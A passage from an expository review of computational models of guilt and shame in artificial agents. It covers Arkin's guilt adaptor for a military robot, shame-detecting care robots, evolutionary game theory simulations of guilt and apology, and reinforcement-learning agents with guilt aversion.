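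The example also leaves out *θ* or implicitly sets it to 0. With an invented *θ* of 30, the bomb would add 0.75 × (77 − 30) = 35.25 points instead of 57.75. Worse, an attack whose only unexpected effect was one step of building damage would add 0.75 × (25 − 30) = −3.75 points, so damaging a building would lower the robot's guilt. A negative number makes sense as a logit, where it means a chance below 50%, but not as an amount of guilt in a system where guilt can only rise. The designer would have to replace negative results with 0.

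### What the demonstration can show

Arkin and colleagues ran the mission in MissionLab, their own simulation software, and describe it as a proof of concept. They chose the weights and the other data arbitrarily and warn against using them in real missions. They suggest that better values could come from simulations or from a learning method not yet developed.

The demonstration shows that the program follows its rules, with unexpected harm raising the guilt variable and the variable disabling the right weapons. It can't show that the adaptor saves lives, because the scenario fixed in advance what harm each attack would do and didn't include a robot without the adaptor for comparison. A more informative test would run many missions with random errors in the robot's estimates, and count civilian deaths with the adaptor, without it, and with simpler rules such as a limit of one unexpected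 death.

The adaptor also depends on somebody noticing the harm. In the example, ground forces discovered the two deaths, and the robot detected only the damaged building. Without ground forces nearby, the same attack would have added 18.75 points instead of 57.75. A robot operating alone in a remote area, where mistakes are hardest to discover, would therefore accumulate the least guilt.

The restriction doesn't correct the cause of the mistake either, because the adaptor doesn't change how the helicopter estimates harm. The helicopter underestimates the harm from its bomb, switches to missiles and underestimates again. Smaller weapons probably limit the damage from the next error, but they don't make an error less likely.

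Arkin and colleagues did plan for learning. After the mission, a review of what had caused the guilt could add new prohibitions to the governor's rules. If the review found that the bomb had done unexpected damage near houses, for example, a new rule could ban bombs there. Such learning would come closest to the constructive change they wanted from guilt, but they had not built it by 2012. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Department of Defense would use Arkin's architecture.

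### One total for every mistake

The adaptor calculates guilt separately for each attack, which fits the act-self criterion. But it then adds the result to a single total, and only the total determines which weapons the robot loses. One could object that guilt is no longer about any particular act once it is added to the total. Arkin and colleagues do not discuss this objection.

Suppose the helicopter mistakes a market stall for a barricade, fires its chain gun at it, and does as much unexpected harm as the bomb did in the published example. Its guilt rises to 57.75. Because the most destructive weapons have the lowest guilt thresholds, the helicopter loses its bombs, which had nothing to do with the mistake, but keeps the chain gun and can make the same mistake again.

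This problem isn't visible in the published scenario because a bomb causes the harm, and bombs are also the first weapons that any guilt would disable. A general restriction therefore looks like a response to the specific act.

Enough guilt from any source stops the robot from attacking anything, so the adaptor resembles the global update in the earlier example of an office assistant, where one bad translation lowered the ratings of all ten skills. Stopping is also closer to the withdrawal that psychologists associate with shame than to making amends. But the guilt total has no effect on reconnaissance, so it's better described as a rating of how far to trust the robot with weapons than as a rating of the whole agent.

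An act-specific adaptor would record each incident, including the weapon, the type of target, the surroundings and the error in the estimate. After the mistake at the market, it could block the chain gun near market stalls until someone had reviewed the incident, but leave the bombs available.

Arkin and colleagues could reply that a robot can seldom determine mid-mission why its estimate was wrong. All its weapons rely on the same sensors and damage estimator, so an error with one is a reason to distrust the others. A robot that blocked only the chain gun near stalls might then bomb a school because of the same fault. When the cause is uncertain and another error could kill someone, restricting too much is safer than restricting too little. The restriction is also temporary, and the review afterwards is the right time to work out which act went wrong and why.

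Arkin and colleagues make part of this argument, stressing that unexpected outcomes can only make the system less destructive, and that its being able to stop using its weapons is "better than not having provided such a mechanism at all".

This is a good defence of the adaptor, but it justifies a general restriction, whereas the stated reason for choosing guilt was that it is specific. It also doesn't explain why the robot should keep the chain gun after misusing it. An adaptor could meet both concerns by disabling the weapon involved as well as the most destructive ones.

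### What the word "guilt" adds to a damage counter

One could describe the adaptor without mentioning emotion. It counts penalty points for unexpected harm and withdraws weapons as the points add up, much as some countries suspend drivers who collect too many points on their licences.

The adaptor does more than count damage. It excludes harm that the robot predicted, responds to criticism and changes what the robot may do. But several of the accounts described earlier tie guilt to harm that the agent could have prevented, whereas the adaptor compares what happened with what the robot expected, which is closer to measuring surprise. If civilians run into the path of a bomb after the robot has released it, the guilt variable rises just as it would after a careless estimate.

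The word "guilt" may still help designers notice what a penalty counter lacks. Human guilt includes a wish to make amends, so designers might have the robot call for medical help or send the location of the wounded to an aid organisation. People who feel guilty also keep thinking about what they did, and the unbuilt review would have given the robot something similar.

But the word "guilt" could mislead people about who is to blame. In the laboratory's survey, 40% of respondents held an autonomous robot responsible for its lethal errors to a significant or very significant extent. Hearing that a robot feels guilty about killing civilians might strengthen that view and draw attention away from the commander who sent it and the designer who gave a civilian death a weight of 1. The survey did not test this, but calling the variable "penalty points" would avoid the risk.

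### Shame in the same laboratory's care robots

In the laboratory's later work, a robot estimates a patient's shame. *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2015) describes a robot designed to sit in on conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Some patients have an "expressive mask", which limits expression in the face, body and voice. Caregivers tend to judge these patients as less sociable, less mentally able and more depressed, and patients who sense this may feel ashamed.

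The robot would estimate how ashamed the patient is and how much empathy the caregiver shows. Pettinati and Arkin divide shame into five components. Three come from other people: feeling out of place, lacking acceptance and facing ridicule. The other two come from within: seeing oneself as flawed, and having the flaw confirmed by failing in front of others.

Software would look for signs of each component. Looking away or using words such as "tense" or "nervous" suggests that the patient feels out of place. A worsening tremor or words such as "deserted" suggest a lack of acceptance. Because the patient's face may show little, the software would also use changes in heart rate, skin temperature and sweating to help detect fear, anger, sadness and frustration.

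The robot then adds the difference between shame and empathy to a running total. In an invented example, a patient's shame is 5 and the caregiver's empathy is 3, so the total is 2. In the next exchange, the patient's shame is 4 and the caregiver changes the subject, showing an empathy of 0, which raises the total to 6. If the upper limit is 5, the robot now uses a subtle gesture to draw the caregiver's attention to the patient's distress. There is also a lower limit, because too much empathy can also be a problem.

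Pettinati and Arkin, who also adopt the act-self criterion, plan to calculate shame with an equation similar to the adaptor's, with a weight for each component and a personal threshold. The same type of equation can therefore represent guilt in a weapon or shame in a patient, depending only on the components chosen, which makes it harder to argue that the adaptor's arithmetic is specific to guilt.

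The caregiver can lower the patient's shame total by showing empathy, but nothing the military robot does can lower its guilt total. Pettinati and Arkin believe that the patient's shame will not fade without this empathy. They left the weights, thresholds and limits to later studies with patients and experts, so the 2015 paper describes an untested design.

Pettinati's *Moral Emotions, Robots, and their Role in Managing Stigma* also puts shame and embarrassment in the model of the patient. *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, by Pettinati and Arkin, describes a later version of the system, which adds a mechanism that chooses how the robot should intervene.

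Arkin acknowledges that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines, which some critics think detaches those people from reality. Giving a care robot its own emotions raises this concern, which largely does not apply to military robots. A care robot that only estimates the patient's shame has less need to display any emotion itself.

*Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes an early-stage project that reused the adaptor's equation. The researchers planned to build robots that can consult several ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and use moral emotions to choose between them when the theories conflict. For example, a robot playing a game with a child might have to decide whether to lose on purpose, which would please the child but involve deception.

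In this project the equation calculates empathy instead of guilt, and *a* represents how much the situation calls for empathy instead of the importance of a military mission. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner intended to start with positive emotions. Guilt and shame appear mainly as feelings the robot should help people avoid.

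## Simulated populations in which guilt and shame evolve

Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable restrained a single robot. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues borrowed its running total and threshold for a population of much simpler agents. They wanted to know whether agents that punish themselves for doing wrong can survive among agents that don't.

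### How a strategy spreads

These simulations use evolutionary game theory. Researchers define a few strategies, which are fixed rules for playing a game, and give one to each agent. The agents play one another and collect points. Each agent then compares its score with another agent's and may copy that agent's strategy. Strategies that earn more points tend to spread, and the rest die out. Occasionally an agent switches to a random strategy, so a strategy that has died out can return.

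In the models by Pereira's group, an agent with score *f*<sub>A</sub> copies an agent with score *f*<sub>B</sub> with this probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>)

The number *β* sets how strongly scores affect whether one agent copies another. When *β* is 1, as in most of these simulations, an agent copies another with the same score half of the time, one that is 1 point ahead 73% of the time, and one that is 1 point behind 27% of the time.

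A shortcut for comparing two strategies is to work out which earns more in a population split evenly between them. In a large population, a lone newcomer with the higher-earning strategy has a better chance of taking over than a lone newcomer with the other.

O'Connor (2016) points out in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* that emotions are not behaviours, and this kind of mathematics deals only with behaviour. The models therefore represent guilt as the penalty for defecting described earlier, plus a possible change in what the agent does next.

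### The price of guilt

In the main simulations of Pereira and colleagues, pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, with the payoffs in the earlier table. An agent's guilt starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever it defects. Once guilt reaches the agent's guilt threshold, *G*, the agent can punish itself by giving up *γ* (gamma) points, which lowers its guilt by 1. Nobody receives those points. Each agent's threshold is either 0, so it feels guilty at once, or infinite, so it never does.

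The agents behave in four different ways:

- Cooperators always cooperate.
- Defectors always defect and never feel guilty.
- Stubborn agents (DGD in the paper) always defect and pay for it each time they feel guilty.
- Reforming agents (DGC) defect at first, pay once they feel guilty, and cooperate from then on.

Pereira and colleagues tested two kinds of guilt. An agent with non-social guilt feels guilty whenever it defects, while one with social guilt feels guilty about defecting only if the other player cooperated or also showed guilt.

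Suppose guilt costs 2 points. The table shows what an agent earns in total over ten rounds:

| Agent, partner | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Reforming, reforming | 7 | 7 |
| Reforming, defector | −11 | 0 |
| Defector, reforming | 18 | 0 |
| Defector, defector | 0 | 0 |

Two reforming agents both defect in the first round and earn nothing. Each then loses 2 points to guilt and earns 1 point in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 7. If a reforming agent with non-social guilt meets a defector, it loses 2 points to guilt and then 1 point a round for nine rounds, while the defector gains 2 a round. In an evenly split population, the reforming agents average −2 and the defectors 9, so defectors take over. Reducing the guilt penalty doesn't help, because the defector still exploits its partner for nine rounds.

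Social guilt stops this because the reforming agent sees that the defector shows no guilt, so it feels none either and keeps defecting. It now averages 3.5 points and the defector averages 0. Reforming agents keep this advantage as long as guilt takes less than 9 points off their score, the amount that two of them earn by cooperating in the last nine rounds.

#### Why guilt must not be too cheap

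Guilt also has to subtract more than 1 point from an agent's score, or stubborn agents do better than reforming ones. A stubborn agent shows guilt after every defection, so a reforming partner keeps cooperating with it. Over ten rounds the stubborn agent earns 18 − 10*γ* from this partner, whereas another reforming agent earns 9 − *γ*. If guilt subtracts 0.5 points, the stubborn agent gets 13 and the reforming agent 8.5. If it subtracts 2, they get −2 and 7.

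Self-punishment works here as a costly signal, which others can trust because it isn't worth faking. A reforming agent punishes itself once and gains nine rounds of cooperation, while a stubborn agent has to punish itself again every round. Pereira and colleagues liken a stubborn agent whose self-punishment is small to someone pretending to feel guilty. A later article on this approach, *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021), describes apology as an honest expression of guilt that shows a commitment to cooperate, even if the victim gains nothing from the apology itself.

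For a game with Ω rounds, in which cooperating costs the agent *c* and gives its partner *b*, reforming agents with social guilt beat both kinds of defecting agent when

*c* < *γ* < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*)

With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and ten rounds, this gives the range from 1 to 9. Longer games and larger benefits widen it.

Yet when all the strategies competed, reforming agents were the most common only when guilt took away between about 1 and 1.5 points. This is because of cooperators, which never lose points to guilt and so, in an evenly split population, earn more than reforming agents whenever guilt takes away more than 1 point. But defectors easily exploit cooperators, and once defectors have taken over, reforming agents can return. The population therefore cycles, and it leaves the reforming stage sooner when guilt takes away more points. When the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost,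 reforming agents stayed the most common up to a guilt penalty of about 5 points.

Pereira and colleagues also tried agents that tolerate some wrongdoing of their own before they feel guilty. An agent with a guilt threshold of 5 defects six times before it reforms, which leaves four rounds for cooperation. For guilt to succeed, the penalty it carries must be between 1 and 4. With a threshold of 8, only one round is left and no penalty works. Even where guilt succeeds, a higher threshold means more defection, so cooperation is highest at the lowest threshold at which reforming agents become common.

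### The cost of noticing other agents' guilt

Social guilt requires an agent to find out whether its partner feels guilty, and in the 2017 model this did not reduce the agent's payoff. Cimpeanu and colleagues subtracted an extra amount, *γ*<sub>s</sub>, from the payoffs of agents with social guilt for signalling their own guilt and observing others'. They also let social and non-social guilt compete in the same population, which gave six strategies: cooperators, defectors, and stubborn and reforming agents with each kind of guilt.

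An agent with social guilt pays the extra cost, *γ*<sub>s</sub>, in every round against a defector, but only once against another social reforming agent. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and ten rounds, social reforming agents beat defectors if *γ* + 11*γ*<sub>s</sub> is less than 9. If guilt costs 2 points (*γ* = 2), noticing it must cost less than about 0.64 points.

The charge also lets non-social guilt spread through a population of social reforming agents, because an agent with non-social guilt gets the same cooperation without having to observe anybody. But agents that don't check for guilt are easy to exploit, and defectors replace them. Social reforming agents can then replace the defectors, and the cycle starts again.

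So far, any agent could meet any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues also put agents on networks, where each agent plays only its direct neighbours and copies only them. They ran every network simulation for a million steps and averaged the last 100,000. The results depended heavily on who could meet whom:

| Population | Connections | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed, 100 agents | Everyone can meet everyone | Social guilt spread if noticing it was cheap, and did best when *γ* was close to *c*. Non-social guilt did not evolve. |
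| Square lattice, 900 agents | Each agent has four neighbours | With *b* = 2 and cheap noticing, social guilt dominated for prices from about 1 to 8. With *b* = 4, plain cooperators often dominated. Some non-social guilt survived. |
| Scale-free network, 1,000 agents | A few hubs have many neighbours, and the average is four | With *b* = 2, results were like the lattice's. With *b* = 4, non-social guilt became common and cooperation was higher than on the lattice. |

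The networks helped because agents on them form clusters. A reforming agent surrounded by cooperators or others like it rarely meets a defector, so non-social guilt can persist in these clusters, although it fails when every agent meets every other.

Clusters also protect agents that feel no guilt. On the lattice with *b* = 4, plain cooperators dominated over a wide range of costs, so much of the cooperation there did not depend on guilt. Measuring what guilt adds requires a comparison with a population of only cooperators and defectors on the same network. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* marks this baseline in some of its graphs for scale-free networks.

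The models also leave out tit-for-tat, an obvious competitor that cooperates first and then repeats whatever its partner did last. Two tit-for-tat agents would earn 10 points each over ten rounds, compared with 7 each for two reforming agents that lose 2 points to guilt. Reforming agents always begin by defecting, so they create the problem that guilt solves. These simulations therefore show that agents with guilt can beat agents that always defect, but not that guilt works better than remembering what a partner did.

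#### Why they modelled guilt and left out shame

*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* justifies choosing guilt over shame on the grounds that guilt urges people to repair what they did, while shame makes them withdraw. It adds that guilty people believe they deserve punishment, even from themselves, which fits the model's self-punishment. But the paper it cites for the link between guilt and repair, by De Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2010), reports experiments in which ashamed people also looked for ways to recover when they thought they could.

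Pereira and colleagues instead call guilt private and shame public, since shame depends on being caught and on having a reputation to lose. Most of the evidence from people contradicts this public-private criterion. It also fits their own results badly, because the guilt that survives in their model is visible to other agents.

#### What they conclude for designers

Both papers conclude that giving artificial agents the capacity for guilt can make a multi-agent system more cooperative, even though agents lose something when they feel guilty. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* adds that designers could use the network's structure to decide where to place agents that can feel guilt. It also recommends that an agent should feel no guilt towards a partner who defects without showing any, or should be able to get rid of that guilt without losing anything.

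The last recommendation makes sense among agents that might exploit each other. It would be a bad rule for Arkin's military robot, whose guilt is about harming civilians. Civilians aren't playing a game with the robot, and nothing they feel or fail to feel makes harming them more acceptable.

A company that controls all its agents can program them to cooperate without waiting for guilt to evolve. The simulation results matter more where many owners run their own agents and copy whatever works, because a cooperative design that earns less than its rivals will disappear.

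### The benefits of guilt before and after a wrong

*The Evolution of Guilt* (O'Connor, 2016) examines how guilt benefits individuals both before and after bad behaviour. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) summarises three benefits from that work.

One benefit of guilt is that it helps people avoid punishment. Someone who expects to feel guilty about stealing from a friend may decide not to steal, and so avoid the friend's revenge. This benefit exists only where others retaliate or punish.

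Guilt can also keep people committed to a risky joint project. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter whose partner leaves gets nothing. A hunter who ignores a passing hare because they expect to feel guilty about leaving gets more meat, provided the partner stays too. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is the best choice whenever the other player cooperates.

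Guilt can repair a relationship after one person wrongs another. Suppose two hunters regularly share meat, and one keeps everything on a day when he is especially hungry. If the other refuses to share next time, the first may refuse in return, and they could go on like this indefinitely. An apology can end the quarrel if the wronged hunter believes it.

Rosenstock and O'Connor reason that if a behaviour is an advantage in some environment, and guilt causes that behaviour in people, then guilt should be an advantage there too. They accept that something other than guilt could cause the same behaviour, just as giraffes could have found other ways to eat without growing long necks. But guilt did evolve in people, so they think it is enough to find the conditions that favoured it.

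This answer works for human evolution but not for machine design. No machine has evolved guilt that needs explaining, and a designer can pick any mechanism that produces the behaviour, so the alternatives to guilt matter to designers.

### Apologies that anyone can fake

An apology is equally useful to a wrongdoer whether or not they intend to cooperate. Rosenstock and O'Connor built a model to find out when guilt can persist despite this.

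Their agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Gaudou and colleagues used, so mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and a lone defector gets 3. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability. At 95%, it lasts 20 rounds on average. In each round, an agent also has a small chance, usually 1%, of doing the opposite of what it intended. There are five strategies:

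- Cooperators always cooperate.
- Defectors always defect.
- Grim triggers cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for the rest of the game.
- Guilt-prone agents play like grim triggers, but they apologise when they defect and forgive partners who apologise.
- Fakers always defect and always apologise.

Guilt is valuable in these simulations because agents sometimes defect by accident. Two agents playing grim trigger stop cooperating for good after one accidental defection, while two guilt-prone agents resume cooperating. However, each apology reduces the guilt-prone agents' payoff, and agents that fake guilt can exploit their willingness to forgive.

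Fakers can fail in two ways: partners may not believe them, or the apology may cost more than it gains. A rough calculation, ignoring accidents and the cost of apologising, shows how much disbelief matters. It assumes that a guilt-prone agent that sees through a faker defects for the rest of the game, which lasts 20 rounds on average:

| Chance that a fake apology works | Rounds in which the faker exploits its partner | Faker's total | Total for each of two guilt-prone agents |
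|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 40.5 | 40 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 33.8 | 40 |

A faker who is always believed does far better than an honest agent. If one fake apology in 20 fails, this advantage almost disappears, because the faker must be believed round after round. Longer games make it even harder for a faker to last. Making agents lose points when they apologise can also reduce this advantage. A faker who is always believed apologises in every round, so losing 1 point per apology lowers its total from 60 to 40.

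Rosenstock and O'Connor then started 10,000 simulations from different mixtures of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone agents and fakers, and recorded how often guilt-prone agents took over. When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, guilt-prone agents took over most often if each apology took 0.4 points from the agent making it. When fake apologies worked 90% of the time, the best deduction was 0.2 points. When they worked less often than that, any deduction made guilt less likely to evolve, since honest agents lost the points too. Guilt did better still if fakers lost more points than honest agents, as might happen when people demand more from someone who seems insincere.

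Even under favourable conditions, guilt may not spread, because a population of defectors can resist invasion by guilt-prone agents. The outcome therefore depends on which strategies are common at the start. The model also assumes that the same agents both apologise and forgive, and Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that it doesn't explain how the two behaviours became linked.

Faked guilt is probably a worse problem in machines than in people, because a program can print an apology using almost no resources, whatever it will do next. To make the apology credible, the designer would have to make the program give up something of value when it apologizes, or let others inspect the guilt variable and the rules that depend on it.

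### Shame as hiding or denying a wrong

*The evolution of shame and guilt* (Shen, 2018) models both emotions together in a small group. Each member has 200 interactions with other members chosen at random. In each interaction, a member who cooperates loses *c* and the partner gains *b*. Members recognise one another and remember their past interactions.

Shen tested ten strategies. Some were well-known ones such as tit-for-tat and always defecting. Three others play tit-for-tat but sometimes defect by mistake, remember having done so, and react when they next meet the victim:

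- Hiding, which stands for shame: the agent avoids the victim, and the program finds it another partner.
- Denying, which also stands for shame: the agent defects against the victim again.
- Amending, which stands for guilt: the agent cooperates with the victim, and does not hit back if the victim retaliates.

If a hiding agent has wronged everyone in the group, it switches to denying. Shen treats denial as defection because one dictionary meaning of "deny" is to refuse to grant something. This reasoning is weak, since a person can deny a past theft without stealing again.

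An agent that amends in this model actually compensates its victim. Suppose *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.25. When an agent defects by mistake against a cooperating partner, it gains 1 point and the partner loses 0.25. If the victim retaliates at their next meeting, an amending agent cooperates anyway, losing 0.25 while the victim gains 1. Each ends up with 0.75 over the two meetings. A hiding agent also gains 1 from its mistake, but it leaves the victim uncompensated and earns another 0.75 with a new partner who doesn't know about the mistake, for a total of 1.75.

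#### When each strategy did best

Shen ran contests between pairs of strategies with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 members, error rates from 1% to 20%, and three values of *c*. One strategy dominated another if its users earned more regardless of how many group members used each. When *b* was two or four times *c*, hiding won the most contests, and amending won fewer than denying. When *b* was only a third larger than *c*, always defecting won the most and hiding came second.

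These rankings depend on two conditions. Always defecting does best when any two members meet too rarely to benefit from cooperating. In a group of 50, each pair meets about four times, which is too few if *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.75 but enough if *c* = 0.25. Hiding works only while the group still has members the agent hasn't wronged. With an error rate of 5%, an agent makes about ten mistakes in 200 interactions. In a group of 20 it can still find a member it hasn't wronged, but in a group of 10 it may run out.

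Shen also put five agents of each strategy together in a group of 50, with *c* = 0.25. The table gives average scores for five of the ten strategies:

| Strategy | 5% errors | 20% errors | 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 117.1 | 99.5 | 85.2 |
| Hiding | 117.9 | 98.1 | 76.1 |
| Amending | 115.0 | 97.4 | 85.3 |
| Denying | 113.7 | 94.2 | 83.1 |
| Always defecting | 83.3 | 82.3 | 81.3 |

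Hiding did best when mistakes were rare, but it did badly when they were common. At a 40% error rate, an agent made about 80 mistakes but had only 49 other agents to hide from. At the lower error rates, the differences between hiding, amending and tit-for-tat were small. Tit-for-tat did well without making any mistakes that could prompt guilt or shame.

The ranking was different when everyone in a group used the same strategy. In groups of 10 and 20, amending had the highest average score of the error-prone strategies at every error rate. It scored slightly higher than hiding in groups of 50 and slightly lower in groups of 100. Groups of deniers did worse than groups of amenders or hiders, and even worse than groups whose members forgot their own mistakes.

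Shen concludes that shame is better for the individual, while guilt is better when groups compete. Deem and Ramsey also raise the possibility that guilt might be bad for the individual but good for the group. Shen's simulations support this only indirectly, because Shen compared average scores and assumed that natural selection would favour the higher ones. In the simulations, no strategy spread by copying or reproduction, and no groups competed.

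Much of hiding's success comes from how the program assigns partners. Shen acknowledges that hiding agents could skip their victims and get replacements, while everyone else had to play whichever partner chance gave them. Real people who avoid someone usually lose an opportunity, and mutual friends may hear what happened. Shen argues that hiding leaves people with a smaller social circle, but the model includes no penalty for this. If each skipped meeting had earned nothing, the hiding agent in the earlier example would have ended with 1 point instead of 1.75.

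### Repair as a starting assumption

In Shen's model, guilt leads to amends because the program defines it that way. If the labels were swapped, so that guilty agents hid and ashamed agents made amends, every score would stay the same. The model can show when hiding scores higher than making amends, but only studies of people, like those described earlier, can show whether shame makes anyone hide.

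Guilt leads to repair less automatically in the models by Pereira's group. Stubborn agents feel guilty but don't change their behaviour, so those models do test whether guilt with reform does better than guilt without it. But no agent can respond to guilt by avoiding its partner, and none compensates its victim.

Kurth's *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?* makes a similar objection to Ramsey and Deem's account, in which people who show guilt arouse empathy and so regain their place in the group. Kurth argues that their description of guilt mirrors research using the TOSCA, the questionnaire that counts repair as part of guilt, and that their account could explain shame equally well. For example, Ramsey and Deem cite studies in which mock jurors were more lenient towards defendants who showed remorse. In some of those studies, the signs of remorse included downcast eyes and a trembling voice,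 which Kurth thinks look more like shame.

This objection also applies to Rosenstock and O'Connor's model. They found that an emotion that leads to apology is more likely to evolve if it is hard to fake. But they note that guilt has no typical facial expression or posture. Shame does, according to Kurth, who thinks it developed from the submissive displays that animals make to dominant rivals. If a visible, involuntary display makes an apology credible, their result may explain shame better than guilt.

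None of these models tests the act-self criterion. Even Shen's "ashamed" agents keep a record of particular acts, avoid only those they have wronged, and otherwise behave normally. An agent that condemned its whole self would presumably withdraw from everyone.

A simulation could test the criterion by varying what agents record. After a mistake, some would store the act and the victim, while others would lower a single rating of themselves. Both kinds could then hide, deny, make amends or carry on, in any combination, and an agent that hid would lose the interaction. If agents that recorded acts came to make amends and those that lowered a rating came to hide, the link between guilt and making amends would be a result of the simulation rather than an assumption.

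## Learning agents that pay a penalty for guilt

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. Over many attempts, it develops its own strategy for collecting as much reward as it can, unlike the agents in the evolutionary simulations, which used fixed strategies or copied each other's.

The designer decides what counts as reward, so guilt can enter as a penalty, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

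*Reward the agent learns from* = points from the game − guilt penalty

The designer still has to decide when the penalty applies and how large it is. Two definitions from economics have shaped most of this work.

### Guilt as letting someone down

In *Guilt in Games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) assume that people dislike giving others less than those others expected. Economists call this guilt aversion. In a simplified form, a player's utility is:

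*U* = own payoff − *θ* × max(0, what the other expected − what the other got)

The number *θ* (theta) is the player's sensitivity to guilt. The "max" means that giving someone more than they expected brings no bonus. Players can't see what others expect, so they act on a guess. The full formula leaves out any part of the shortfall that the player could not have prevented.

*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) gives the example of a traveller tipping a taxi driver. Suppose she has $20, believes the driver expects $5, and has a *θ* of 2. If she tips $5, she keeps $15 and feels no guilt. If she tips $3, she keeps $17 but loses 2 × 2 = 4 to guilt, which leaves 13. If she tips nothing, she ends up with 20 − 10 = 10. She therefore tips the $5 she thinks the driver expects, as would anyone with a *θ* above 1. With a *θ* of 0.5, she would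 do best to tip nothing, which would leave her with 17.5.

Guilt aversion can also leave players stuck in mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table given earlier, a player who expects mutual cooperation expects 1 point and gets −1 if the partner defects. The partner gains 1 point by defecting but lets the player down by 2, so any *θ* above 0.5 makes cooperation better. But if both players expect defection, each expects 0 points and gets 0, so nobody is let down and defecting remains the best choice however large *θ* is. The fixed penalty for defecting described earlier doesn't have this weakness.

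### Agents that model what a partner expects

In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) built a penalty for guilt into learning agents. The agents use theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Each agent estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. From these estimates, it calculates how many points the partner expects.

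The agents played versions of the stag hunt described earlier. In one version, the payoffs to the agent and its partner were:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 30, 0 | 20, 20 |

Suppose the agent puts both probabilities at 50%. It calculates that its partner expects 22.5 points, the average of 40, 0, 30 and 20. If both hunt hare, the partner gets 20, which is 2.5 too few. With a *θ* of 10, the agent loses 25 points to guilt and ends up with −5. It would do better to hunt stag alone and get 0, because it avoids guilt by leaving all the hares to its partner. Any *θ* above 8 has this effect, and Nguyen and colleagues used 200.

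If the agent instead puts both probabilities at 20%, the partner expects only 19.2 points. Two hare hunters get 20 each, so neither incurs a guilt penalty and neither has an incentive to switch to hunting the stag. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that agents with such low expectations have to raise them during training before guilt can help.

They compared their agents with several others:

| Environment | Comparison agents | Result |
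|---|---|---|
| The payoff table above, for 500 steps | Guilt-averse agents that did not update their estimate of what the partner believed | The full agents cooperated more, especially when both started out unlikely to hunt stag. |
| A tournament of 5,000 rounds between random pairs | "Pavlov" agents, which hunt stag more often after both players made the same choice and less often after a mismatch | Groups of full agents earned more. In small groups, adding one to a group of Pavlov agents also raised earnings. |
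| A 4 × 4 grid on which agents walk to their prey | Selfish learners, agents averse to inequality, and guilt-averse agents without the updating | Selfish learners did not learn to cooperate. The others did about equally well if they started near the stag. If they started near the hares, the full agents learned fastest. |
| An island with a beast to attack together and treasure to collect alone | Agents with the same method of exploring but no guilt | The agents with guilt learned to attack the beast together sooner. |

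This is an early result from small games. After each game, the agents also received a record of whether each player had cooperated, which agents in other settings would have to judge for themselves. The comparisons did not include a flat penalty for hunting hare, so they can't show whether modelling a partner's expectations works better than a simple rule.

The stag hunt is also an easier test than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because even a selfish partner does best by joining an agent that hunts stag.

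### What has followed

Other researchers have since trained agents to cooperate without guilt. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) introduces agents that earn extra reward for repaying others, by raising a partner's score after it helps them and lowering it after it harms them. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two agents based on language models played the stag hunt repeatedly, and in 90% of ordinary runs they ended up hunting hare instead of cooperating to hunt stag. They cooperated when one agent was trained to influence how the other learned.

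In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) asked how large the guilt penalty should be. They used data from an experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their own happiness. They measured guilt as the extra drop in happiness when a partner did badly because of the participant's choice rather than the partner's own. This gave a weight of 1.118.

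They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. An agent that chose the lottery paid a penalty if its partner got less than the lottery's average payoff. The penalty was the shortfall times the weight:

| Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People | 48.4% |

Mehta and Shah conclude that measuring the weight in people works better than choosing it by hand, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt at all or with several times as much. The weight also has a different meaning in people, where it is a number of happiness points per bad outcome, than in the agents, where it multiplies the partner's lost payoff. Safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, so a slightly larger weight chosen by hand might have matched people better.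 Mehta and Shah also trained each version only once, so the difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance.

### Guilt as having more than others

An older kind of learning agent pays a penalty for being better off than the rest of its group. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. For agent *i* in a group of *N*:

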